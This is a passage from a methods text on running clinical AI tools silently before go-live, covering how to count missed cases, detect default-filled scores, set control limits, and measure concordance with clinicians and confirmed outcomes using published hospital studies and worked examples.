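Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues (2024), in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, describe a tool at the University of Pennsylvania that checks abdominal CT scans for fatty liver. Over 60 days, its server received 2,697 scans. A separate search of the hospital's reporting database found 3,178 scans with suitable procedure codes, so 481 had never reached the server. The tool was already in live use, but the same comparison can identify missing cases in a silent run.

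Even that search was not fully independent of the tool. Both selected scans by procedure code, so a scan with the wrong code would be missing from both counts. A better source is a record created before the tool's trigger, such as patient registration or the laboratory's specimen log. For a small run, someone can walk through a ward on a few random days and compare the patients in the beds with the software's list.

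*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used several outside sources in its 2026 silent run of P-WIN, a model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. The team checked admissions against the hospital's admission and transfer records, and took deterioration events from a cardiac arrest database, a patient registry and medication records.

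Eligible patients can also move between units. The COVID-19 pandemic began while St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto was silently running CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care among general medicine patients. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital moved some of these patients to other units and created new care teams, so the developers had to make sure the software still found the right people. A count of patients on the original ward could not have shown whether the software missed those who moved, because the count would have left them out.

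The other difficulty is deciding who was eligible in the first place. Of the 2,697 scans that reached the Pennsylvania server, the software rejected 1,706 because their image slices were too thick, too thin or uneven. It analysed the other 991 and delivered 784 results. The completion rate up to delivery could therefore be:

- 25%, counting every scan with a suitable code (784 of 3,178)
- 79%, counting only the scans that the tool accepted (784 of 991)
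- about 67%, counting the accepted scans plus the roughly 177 that would have qualified among the 481 that never arrived, if the software had rejected those at the same rate

The last figure is the fairest measure of how well the system worked, because the designers never intended the tool for the rejected scans. The first matters more to a radiologist who wants to know how often a result will be available. A hospital should publish both and treat a technical limit as an exclusion only if the specification listed it before the run. Otherwise, a team could reclassify any failure as an exclusion afterwards.

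### How missing cases distort the results

If 100 patients among the completed cases developed the condition and the tool flagged 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. If another 25 patients with the condition never received a score, the tool would have caught only 80 of 125, or 64%. In general:

Sensitivity across all cases = sensitivity among completed cases × share of all events that occurred among completed cases

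Here that is 80% × 100/125 = 64%, the share of patients the hospital would catch. The 80% measures only how well the model works when it runs. Late outputs lower the 64% further.

Sensitivity can drop even if the missing patients are no sicker than the rest. In the worked example, 231 visits never received a score. If the condition were as common in those visits as in the completed cases, it would have been present in about 14 of them, and sensitivity would be 70%. If it were present in 25, it would be nearly twice as common as in the completed cases.

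The run is likely to miss patients who deteriorate soon after arrival, because they have few measurements on file and may die or move to another unit before the first score. P-WIN caught 73% of 99 events at least an hour ahead. The events it caught came a median of 151 hours after admission, against 25 hours for those it missed. Tweedy and colleagues also excluded 17 events from the first hour of a stay, because no alert could have come an hour before them. This is fair when judging the model, but clinicians would have had no warning of those events either. Adding all 17 back would lower the sensitivity to about 62%, although some may have been repeat events in the same child.

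Missing cases can also be healthier than average. Doctors order fewer blood tests for patients who look well, so a tool that needs a recent result will mostly score patients someone is already worried about. The proportion of its alerts that are correct will then look higher than it would be across all the patients the specification covers.

Missing outcomes create a different problem, because the hospital has a score but can't tell whether it was right. In the worked example, 84 visits have missing outcomes. If the tool flagged 10 of them, sensitivity among the timely cases could range from 46%, if the condition was present in all 74 unflagged visits and none of the flagged ones, to 82%, if the reverse were true. The low figure is very unlikely, but the range is wide because the condition is rare, so a few dozen unknown outcomes could change the estimate substantially. Reviewing the 84 charts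 would take little work and would remove the doubt.

### Scores that hide a failure

When data are missing, a tool can return nothing or fill the gap and return a score anyway. An empty result shows up in the counts, but a score based on filled-in data looks like a completed case.

*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a triage system for patients who speak Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. An early version switched to keyword matching when no model was available. In a test, this fallback sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message. The team didn't keep the script that produced the exact rates, so the paper gives only the direction of the result. The current version returns an error, tells staff to do the triage themselves and adds nothing to the queue, because the team reasoned that nobody triages a patient whom the system has already triaged.

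Most defaults are less obvious. In the Massachusetts sepsis run, Dutta and colleagues replaced a blank oxygen field with "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. That is sensible for a single blank, but if the oxygen data stopped arriving altogether, a patient on a ventilator would appear to be breathing room air and would still get a score, probably one that was too low. The model also accepted blanks in every other field, so a count of scores alone would not reveal a patient with hardly any data.

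Old data can have the same effect. P-WIN uses the most recent stored data when a request to the record system fails. CHARTwatch can reuse a data extract up to three hours old, and it fills individual gaps with the patient's last value or, if there is none, an average. These are reasonable ways to keep a live alert running, but in a silent run they can make an outage look like a group of patients whose condition hasn't changed.

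A tool may store a score that it should not have produced. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* used records from 2,000 emergency visits. All of them had a score, but a quality check had rejected the input for 48. Counting scores would give a completion rate of 100% at that step, although only 97.6% of the visits had acceptable input. The authors don't count the 48 scores from rejected inputs as valid clinical outputs.

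To fix this, the team can store with each score which inputs were new, old or defaults. CHARTwatch already calculates the hours since each measurement for its model, and evaluators can use the same number to see how stale the data were. The team should also decide before the run which inputs a usable score requires. *Prospective validation protocol for artificial intelligence-assisted standardization of Coma Recovery Scale-Revised scores* sets this rule for a tool that reads brain-wave recordings. If the software can't process the recording, it may use findings from the written report. If those are missing too, the case counts as a technical failure and stays in the feasibility results.

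A simple test is to send the tool an invented patient with an empty chart, then cut off one data source at a time in a testing copy of the record system. Fixed rules need this test most because they tend to fail by not firing, so the log has to record each time a rule runs as well as each time it fires. Language models can instead write a fluent answer about a patient whose notes never arrived. For these systems, "inputs present" should mean that the log shows which documents reached the model.

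### What to watch each day and week

| Measure | How often | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found and scored | Daily | The independent count of eligible cases |
| Blank, default and impossible values, for each field | Daily | The usual rate for that field |
| Delay from data entry to stored output | Daily | The time limit in the specification |
| Failures by site, shift and patient group | Weekly | The rate among all other cases |
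| Confirmed outcomes | Weekly | Cases whose follow-up period has ended |

The number of cases a model scores means little without the number that were eligible. The Great Ormond Street model for children with heart disease scored 218 admissions in January 2024 and 142 in June, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. A drop like that could come from fewer admissions or a broken data feed, and only an independent count of admissions can show which.

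Tracking missing values separately for each field matters because an average over hundreds of inputs can hide the loss of one. A sudden fall in missing values also deserves attention. In *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission*, the nurse's written description was missing from 9.46% of visits in the development period and 0.18% in the later test period. Even if this is an improvement, it means that documentation changed between the two periods. Some values are present but useless, such as the body temperature of 700 °C that the CHARTwatch team found in its records.

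Delay is easy to understate. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends keeping three times separate for a blood result, as they may be hours apart: when staff took the sample, when the laboratory produced the result and when clinicians could see it. The model's running time is often a small part of the total delay. The Pennsylvania radiologists wanted results within 10 minutes of a finished scan, and the average turnaround was 2.8 minutes, but the team measured it from when the first image reached the server.

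The schedule also adds to the delay. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that hospital deterioration models update anywhere from immediately to every four hours. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a model for finding patients who might benefit from palliative care. It originally ran whenever a new laboratory result arrived, but this overloaded the computers, so the team switched to running it every four hours. A four-hour interval is probably fine for palliative care, but it could use up the entire four-hour window of San Diego's sepsis model.

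Failures need to be broken down by site and shift because the average can look good even when one site or night shift does badly. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned to compare their Toronto model's accuracy by patients' age and first language. Breaking down missing scores the same way would show whether the tool leaves some groups out.

The team should include outcomes only for cases whose follow-up has ended, so that a patient discharged last week isn't counted as a failure. The hospital also needs someone to build a system that collects outcomes. The palliative-care team planned to build one but put it off as other work piled up, and monitored only the model's predictions.

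### Setting control limits

Every measure varies from day to day. Control limits mark the range that chance alone would usually produce, so that the team investigates only unusual days. For a proportion such as the share of eligible visits that the software finds, the standard limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual proportion and n is the number of eligible visits in the period. If the software usually finds 95% of 100 visits a day, the lower limit is 88.5%. Over a week with 700 visits, it is 92.5%. If a fault reduced the share found to 92%, an ordinary day would still fall within the daily limits, but the weekly figure would fall below its limit. Daily charts are therefore useful for detecting outages, and weekly charts for detecting small, persistent losses. A site with only ten visits a day would have a daily lower limit of 74%, so the team should combine its figures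 by week.

The team should calculate the usual proportion from the first few weeks of stable running, leaving out days with known faults. The limits should then stay fixed, because limits that the team keeps recalculating will drift along with the problem. Limits set at three standard deviations give roughly one false alarm in every 370 checks. A team with 40 daily charts should expect one about every nine days, and may want to require two days in a row outside the limits before a minor measure triggers an alarm.

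CHARTwatch's figures after go-live suggest that the number of patients scored each day is a better check for faults than the number of alerts. It sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day, and none on 56 of 584 days. If alerts came at random at that rate, about 43 days would have none, so a day without alerts is weak evidence of a fault. The number of patients on the service is much steadier, with a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If the software scores fewer than about 62 patients in a day, something has probably gone wrong. Pou-Prom and colleagues charted the daily alerts against their median and quartiles. This shows the alert load clearly, but about half of ordinary days can fall outside the quartiles, so they can't be used as alarm limits.

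The formula also doesn't suit delays, because a few very slow runs raise the average. CHARTwatch's mean run time was 197 seconds, with a standard deviation of 121, so a lower limit three standard deviations below the mean would be negative. Charting the proportion of outputs that miss the time limit is better.

Control limits detect change, so they will not reveal that a tool has missed a fifth of its patients since the first day. The hospital therefore also needs a minimum completion rate. There is no accepted figure, but the hospital can derive one from the sensitivity formula. If it wants to catch at least 70% of events and expects the model to flag 80% of those it scores in time, at least 87.5% of events (70 ÷ 80) must occur in patients the model scores in time.

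### When to stop or restart

Nobody relies on the alerts during a silent run, so a failure usually means only lost data, unless the run slows down the hospital's other systems. Tweedy and colleagues could not measure how much load P-WIN put on the record system's server, and overload did happen with the palliative-care model. If clinicians' screens start to lag, the team should stop the run immediately and investigate afterward.

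*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive medicine, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits. Patients who arrive while a silent run is paused are still eligible and should be counted as missed by the tool. Engineers can later rerun these cases on the data as they stood at the time to help judge the model's accuracy, but those outputs cannot count as timely.

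Whether to resume or start again depends on the repair:

- If the team restarts a server or restores a lost connection and changes nothing else, the run can continue.
- If the repair changes which patients the software finds, which data it receives or how it processes them, the locked version has changed and a new run begins.
- If only outcomes are missing, the team can collect them later without interrupting anything.

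Early versions of CHARTwatch used medications and nurses' notes. During the silent run, the team found that the database connections were unreliable, so it dropped both sources. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that this did not affect performance.

The Toronto intensive-care protocol calls for logging every system failure and its likely cause, such as corrupted data, a surge in load or a malfunction. If the same cause keeps forcing pauses, extending the run will only produce more missing cases.

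### What published runs report

Nobody appears to have counted how many silent runs publish completion figures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor it. One of the 18 tracked both technical failures and routing failures, where a case does not reach the right software. The existing figures usually cover one or two steps of the chain.

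P-WIN has some of the most detailed timing data from a silent run. Over 90 days, the software collected data and calculated new scores every 30 minutes. A cycle took a median of 8.2 minutes, 98% finished within 15 minutes, and 18 cycles (0.4%) took longer than 30 minutes. A blood result that arrived just after a cycle began could therefore take about 38 minutes to affect a score. Tweedy and colleagues also report that requests for patient data failed intermittently, and they say hospitals should fix such failures before go-live. The main text doesn't give the number of failed requests or of scores that relied on old data.

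Technical tests of the Toronto intensive-care pipeline found a median delay of 4.6 seconds, but one in ten outputs took more than 64 seconds. That is still fast enough for intensive care, though the median alone would be misleading. A brain-tumour model in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* took an average of 2.9 minutes per scan, with 90% of scans finished in under 4.5 minutes. By then, the scanner had been sending images for around 40 minutes.

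Failure counts are easier to find for tools that are already in use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports on three models that analyse heart angiograms at the Montreal Heart Institute, after earlier silent testing. In about six weeks, the platform created 607 jobs from 413 studies and completed 515 of the jobs (84.8%). All 92 failures occurred because the study contained no suitable diagnostic images. The platform's work list gives a reason whenever a model doesn't run, so staff can see these failures. If those studies were never suitable, the completion rate among eligible jobs was 100%. However, the total comes from the platform's own list, which can't include a study the platform failed to retrieve.

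CHARTwatch ran for 99.6% of the 14,016 hours after go-live. It was down for 52.5 hours, of which 32.5 were unplanned. Uptime doesn't measure how many patients had enough data for a useful score.

Silent runs of language models need the same counts. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searched for side effects of cancer treatment in 884 clinical notes over three months in 2025. It produced 31,824 judgments, exactly 36 per note, so every note in the results has a full set. Any note the system never received or failed to process would be missing from the 884 and from every accuracy figure based on them.

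## Measuring concordance with clinicians and confirmed outcomes

Concordance is agreement between the tool's hidden output and a stated comparator, such as a doctor's decision or a confirmed diagnosis. A claim of "92% concordance" means little unless the comparator is named, because a tool can agree with the doctor and still be wrong about the patient.

### Choosing a comparator

| Comparator | What agreement shows | What it can hide |
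|---|---|---|
| The treating clinician's action | The tool would have recommended what the patient received | Errors that the tool and the clinician share |
| A blinded reviewer's judgment | Another clinician, reading the same record, reaches the tool's conclusion | One reviewer's habits, and anything missing from the record |
| A panel's verdict | Several experts reach the tool's conclusion after discussion | Errors that are common among experts |
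| A later confirmed outcome | The tool was right about what happened to the patient | Events that treatment prevented or that nobody tested for |

The treating clinician's action is the easiest comparator to obtain, since it is already in the record, but a tool scored against it gets credit for repeating the clinician's mistakes. Suppose doctors prescribe unnecessary antibiotics to 200 of 1,000 patients with colds. A tool that recommends antibiotics for the same 200 has perfect concordance with usual care, while one that correctly recommends none has 80%. An alert that always agreed with the doctor would add nothing, so a tool could help or do harm only where the two disagree.

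A tool can also agree with doctors because it is detecting their decisions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, and a model may respond to the order rather than to the patient's condition. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* cites a study of an early Epic sepsis model whose AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An updated version did much better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 overall and 0.80 to 0.90 under a similar restriction. A hospital can repeat this check in its own silent run by scoring only outputs produced before the first relevant test order or treatment.

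Some confirmed outcomes are themselves clinicians' decisions. For the Toronto model that read infants' kidney ultrasounds, the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. As Kwong and colleagues acknowledge, the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgment, the family's preferences and the guidelines at the time. For tissue diagnoses on which pathologists often disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests expert consensus, additional laboratory tests or patient outcomes as the reference standard. A molecular test is usually the best of these where one exists, because its result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the slide.

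The choice of comparator can reverse the conclusion about a tool. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) tested ten language models on past records from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of senior specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on their own diagnosis before seeing the ward's or a model's. All ten models scored higher on average than the ward diagnoses when measured against the specialists' diagnoses. If the researchers had used the ward diagnosis as the reference standard, the models would have lost marks wherever they were right and the ward was wrong.

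The panels could also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues sent the 20 cases on which the panels and models disagreed most to more senior specialists, whose verdicts tended to favour the models. Cases selected this way can't show how often the panels were wrong overall, and the senior specialists saw both answers before deciding. Still, a hospital that treats a panel's verdict as the truth may count a good tool's correct answers as errors.

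A hospital should use a confirmed outcome as the reference standard if it has one that doesn't depend on the treating team's opinion. Otherwise, it should use a blinded panel's judgment. Comparing the tool's output with the treating clinician's action is also worthwhile, but the result should be reported separately. That comparison shows how often the tool's output would conflict with current practice, and the hospital can then use the reference standard to determine how often the tool is right in those cases.

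### Percent agreement, kappa and positive agreement

In this invented example, a hospital compares a tool's hidden output with the treating clinician's judgment for 1,000 patients.

| | Clinician: yes | Clinician: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: yes | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| System: no | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of patients on whom the two agree:

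(30 + 920) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

Nearly all of this agreement comes from patients whom nobody was worried about, so, as with simple accuracy, software that never raised an alert would do just as well.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The system says yes to 6% of patients and the clinician to 5%. If the two were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of patients and no to 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3%, so they would agree on 89.6%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two actually cover:

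(0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The software that never alerts scores 0.

Positive agreement leaves out the patients whom both sides passed over. It is twice the number of shared yeses, divided by all the yeses from either side:

(2 × 30) ÷ (60 + 50) = 55%

This is the easiest of the three to interpret for a rare condition. When either the system or the clinician flags a patient, the other flags the same patient only about half the time.

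Kappa is harder to compare between hospitals because it depends on how common the condition is. If the two sides still disagreed on 50 patients, but the other 950 were split evenly between those where both said yes and those where both said no, percent agreement would still be 95% and kappa would be 0.90. Researchers' labels for kappa don't help much either. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards*, which compares ChatGPT's advice with the decisions of cancer specialists, follows a common convention and calls anything below 0.20 "poor". But *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, the Singapore study, describes a kappa of 0.784 between senior doctors as "moderate" and one of 0.772 between the chatbot's repeated answers as "substantial". Hospitals should publish the four counts so that anyone can calculate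 all these figures.

None of the three statistics shows whether the system or the clinician was right. The 30 patients whom only the system flagged could be false alarms or cases that the clinician missed. If the comparator can serve as a reference standard, sensitivity and positive predictive value are more useful, because they separate the system's missed cases from its false alarms. Here they would be 60% (30 of 50) and 50% (30 of 60).

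### Reviewing patients the tool did not flag

Reviewers naturally start with the alerts because there are fewer of them and they look more interesting, but the alerts include none of the cases the tool missed. Suppose a tool scores 2,000 patients and flags 100, and reviewers confirm that 40 of the 100 have the condition. The positive predictive value is 40%, but this review gives no information about sensitivity because the other 1,900 patients haven't been checked.

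They then review a random 190 of the 1,900 unflagged patients and find 4 with the condition. It is tempting to add up the charts and report that the tool caught 40 of 44 cases, or 91%. That is wrong, because the reviewers read every flagged chart but only one in ten of the others. Each missed case they found stands for ten:

- Estimated missed cases: 4 × (1,900 ÷ 190) = 40
- Estimated sensitivity: 40 ÷ (40 + 40) = 50%

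The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on only four patients. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases is about 11 to 101, so sensitivity could plausibly be from 28% to 78%. Reviewing more charts would narrow the range.

A more efficient option is to review a larger share of the patients most likely to be missed cases. The team could divide the 1,900 patients into 300 who scored just below the threshold and 1,600 who scored well below it, then review 100 of the first group and 80 of the second. Each case found in the first group would count as 3, and each case found in the second as 20. This usually gives a better estimate for the same effort, although a single case among the low scorers would raise the estimate by 20. The team has to record each group's sampling rate during the run because the weights depend on it.

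Letting clinicians choose which cases to check is worse than taking a small random sample, because nobody knows how they chose. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* discusses a tool that identified surgical patients who might need shared care from another medical team. The tool handled 6,193 cases, and physicians gave feedback on 1,077 of them (17%). The reported sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 74% describe only those 1,077 cases. The physicians had also seen the tool's recommendations, which may have led some of them to agree with it.

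Reviewing only the disagreements creates a similar problem. In the table of 1,000 patients, reviewers would read 50 charts and assume that the other 950 judgments were correct. If 2% of the 920 patients whom neither side flagged had the condition, the hospital would miss about 18 cases. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends that second reviewers check a sample covering every kind of result, rather than only the alerts or disagreements.

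### The Toronto intensive-care protocol

For some conditions, no later test can show whether the model or the clinician was right. Tonekaboni and colleagues' 2022 protocol for the intensive care unit at the Hospital for Sick Children addresses this by collecting clinicians' judgments at the bedside. The unit has 42 beds and admits about 200 children a month. The researchers planned to run the model silently for six months, long enough to rate as many as 1,200 patients.

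The model reads signals such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen from the bedside monitors and updates its estimate of the child's risk every minute. The team trained it on cardiac arrests because the records contain no label for deterioration in general. But children deteriorate in many other ways, and doctors often step in before an arrest, so arrests alone can't show whether a warning was right.

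Each rating has four steps:

1. The evaluator goes to a bed and scans its QR code with a tablet. This opens the right patient's page and ensures that the evaluator is at the bedside.
2. Before seeing the model's output, the evaluator places the child in a broad risk category.
3. The app shows the model's recent estimates as a line. The evaluator can drag the latest point to a different category.
4. The evaluator can write a note explaining the correction.

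The evaluators are trainee doctors from the unit who aren't caring for its patients at the time. They already watch for children at risk as part of their job, so in the study they mostly record judgments they would make anyway. They volunteer after an open meeting about the model and receive compensation.

Comparing a clinician's two ratings shows how far the model's output changed their mind. The team also planned to use the notes to identify which complications the model tends to miss. However, the protocol uses the rating from after the reveal to track the model's performance over time. This probably overstates the model's performance, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The rating from before the reveal is a better comparator.

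Even that rating may not be independent when an evaluator returns to the same child, because the evaluator may remember the model's earlier estimate or a colleague's comment that the app displayed. A hospital that copies the design could analyse each evaluator's first rating of each child separately. It should also give evaluators a random list of beds and times, because they will probably visit the sickest children most often if they choose for themselves.

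*RiskFix* (Morgenshtern, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the app. Six clinicians from outside the research team tried it in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, in scenarios where the model's score fitted the patient and scenarios where it didn't. Clinicians can change only the latest estimate, which stops them from revising an old judgment once they know what happened. The app also assumes that the clinician agrees with the model unless they move the point. That saves time on a busy unit, but if an emergency calls a clinician away, the app records agreement that they never expressed. An "agree" button would prevent this and add only one tap.

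In 2023, the team still described the silent trial as planned, and it appears to have published no results since. The protocol is useful as a design, but there is no evidence yet that trainees on a busy unit would complete enough ratings or that the model's output agrees with their ratings.

### Sorting the disagreements

A count of disagreements becomes much more useful once reviewers work out what caused each one.

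| Cause | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| System error | The tool had the right data and still reached a conclusion that the record contradicts | Look for a pattern among similar cases |
| Clinician error | The information available at the time supported the tool, and the clinician overlooked or misjudged it | Count it as a possible benefit of the tool |
| Missing data | The tool or the clinician lacked information that the other had | Repair the data feed, or list the gap as a known limit |
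| True ambiguity | Reviewers with the same information still disagree | Report it separately and don't force a verdict |

Reviewers should check for missing data first, because it can look like either kind of error. A model that never received a blood result may seem to have misjudged the patient. Or a nurse may see that a child's alarming heart rate is due to crying, which the record would not show. The notes in the Toronto protocol are meant to capture such details while the evaluator is still at the bedside.

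Reviewers should also not know which judgment came from the tool, because their opinion of AI may affect the result. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 past visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the treating clinician, without being told which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. This method tests the treating clinician's work in the same way as the tool's, instead of assuming the clinician was right.

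Hindsight is harder to remove. A reviewer who knows that the patient died will find warning signs in almost any chart. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends showing reviewers only what was visible at the time, revealing the record in stages and locking each judgment before the next stage. It also recommends including patients who had no later complication. A patient who recovers unaided may still have been in danger when the tool flagged them, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the alert was false.

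Sorting the disagreements also shows how much the alerts would add. In the table of 1,000 patients, suppose the 30 shared alerts are correct and reviewers find that, of the system's other 30 alerts, 12 were correct cases that clinicians had missed and 18 were false alarms. After go-live, 42 of the 60 alerts would be correct, a positive predictive value of 70%, but only 12 (20%) would identify something clinicians had missed. Some of the shared alerts might still help if they came earlier than the clinician's own judgment, so the hospital should also compare the times.

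The causes are not always easy to separate. In the Singapore study, the chatbot's answer was, all three times, that a patient should stop empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of the correct three. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug family but named only a related drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. Reviewers could call this missing data, because the protocol didn't mention empagliflozin, or a system error, because the rule applied to it anyway.

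The team added empagliflozin to the protocol and asked the question again. All three answers were right, which raised overall accuracy from 96.7% to 97.9%. The repair was sensible, but the higher figure comes from retesting the chatbot on the question that had exposed the fault. The study also counts three answers to each of 80 questions as 240 separate results when it tests whether accuracy exceeds 95%, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Under the locked-version rule, the amended protocol would need a new run with new questions.

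### Measuring agreement between reviewers

A hospital learns little from concordance with one reviewer if another reviewer would have answered differently. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between reviewers at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that was testing a language-model tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits.

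The two physicians' scores were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on whether they were judging the history, tests, diagnosis or treatment. That measure is lenient, because a 2 and a 3 count as agreement even though only the 2 means an error. Kappa for whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, even though the physicians had received training, worked examples of each score and regular opportunities to ask questions.

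Reviewers' errors can make an accurate tool look inaccurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a perfect tool flags exactly those 50, and a reviewer judges 90% of patients correctly, whether or not they have the condition. The reviewer identifies 45 of the 50 and wrongly adds 95 of the other 950. Measured against this reviewer, the tool catches only 45 of 140 cases, a sensitivity of 32%.

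The Singapore study shows the same problem on a small scale. The chatbot's first answer matched the senior doctor's decision in 53 of 58 cases. Graders marked only 2 of all 80 first answers as inaccurate, using hospital guidelines first, then international evidence, and then expert consensus. So they must have accepted at least three of the five answers that differed from the senior doctor's. Preoperative questions often have more than one safe answer, and the study explicitly allowed for this.

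At a minimum, two reviewers should independently judge a random sample of the cases, and a third should settle any disagreements. The hospital should report how often the two agreed before any discussion, since later agreement may only reflect one reviewer persuading the other. If kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is low, the question is often too vague. Reviewers will agree more often on whether a patient needed a ventilator within 24 hours than on whether the patient was deteriorating.

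*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* points out that high agreement shows a judgment is reproducible, but not that it is valid. For example, two reviewers who learned the same outdated definition of sepsis can agree on a case and both be wrong.

### Scoring free-text advice

A sepsis alert is either on or off, but a language model may write four sentences containing two good suggestions, a harmless omission and a wrong dose. The simplest solution is to make the system return a fixed category along with its text, as Penda's AI Consult tool does. The tool uses GPT-4o and runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is advisory, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

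From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to 57 clinicians and ran it silently for another 49. Korom and colleagues used the hidden outputs to see which warnings the second group would have received. About 40% of that group's visits ended with at least one unresolved red warning, but the figure fell to about 20% among clinicians who could see the tool.

Korom and colleagues then compared the final colours with ratings from the physicians, who didn't know about the tool. The results combine visits in which clinicians saw the output with visits in which it was hidden.

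| Physicians found an error in | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours correspond to the physicians' judgments for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests ordered. The researchers could report the green column only because they sampled visits at random instead of reviewing only those with warnings. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the tool had rated green, although some of those errors must reflect disagreement among the physicians. The tool and the physicians also read the same notes, so poor note-taking could lead both to object to a visit in which the patient received good care.

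A correct colour doesn't guarantee correct advice, because a red warning can identify a real mistake and then recommend the wrong drug. Reviewers therefore have to score the text as well. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, recommends in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* that clinicians judge five things:

- whether the answer is helpful
- whether the system understood the question
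- whether the facts are correct
- whether anything important is missing
- whether following the advice could harm the patient

CHAI lists this review as a task for after go-live, but a silent run provides everything needed to do it beforehand. For the period before go-live, CHAI suggests targets of at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, citations that reviewers can always verify, and invented content in fewer than 5% of answers that cite references.

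Harm needs its own score alongside those targets. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a tool used at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found that its advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases and that it invented content in 3.4%. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. A silent run could have measured how often the tool gave harmful advice, but only live use could show how often clinicians would act on it.

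Invented content, or "hallucination", is also a poor basis for comparing studies because researchers define it differently. In the Kenyan study, most hallucinations were wrongly expanded abbreviations or drug names. In the Singapore study, the word means any departure from guidelines that could harm a patient, and a harmless departure is called a "deviation". Separate scores for the type of mistake and the severity of possible harm are clearer.

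Reviewers should score the advice before they see any other score. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a computer program marked cancer-treatment advice as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and two oncologists then judged whether each mark was appropriate. This let two doctors cover 69 types of cancer, but approving a plausible mark is easier than working out the answer from scratch. Only 25 of the 225 answers went to both doctors, too few to measure their agreement precisely.

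Hiding whether an answer came from AI may matter less. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared 75 blinded and 75 unblinded ratings of language-model answers and found a median satisfaction of 4 out of 5 in both. But the two groups differed in more than blinding, because the blinded physicians rated answers that someone else had obtained, while the unblinded physicians rated answers they had obtained themselves. The ratings also measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. Blinding takes so little effort that a hospital should probably do it anyway.

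Language models can also copy the clinician, because the notes they receive often contain the clinician's diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 written cases, presented either alone or with a clinician's reasoning, and told them to reach their own conclusions. The models' advice improved when the reasoning was good and got worse when it was misleading. A hospital can check for this during a silent run by sending each case twice, once with the clinician's assessment and once without it. If the advice agrees with the clinician only when the assessment is included, the model is copying the assessment.

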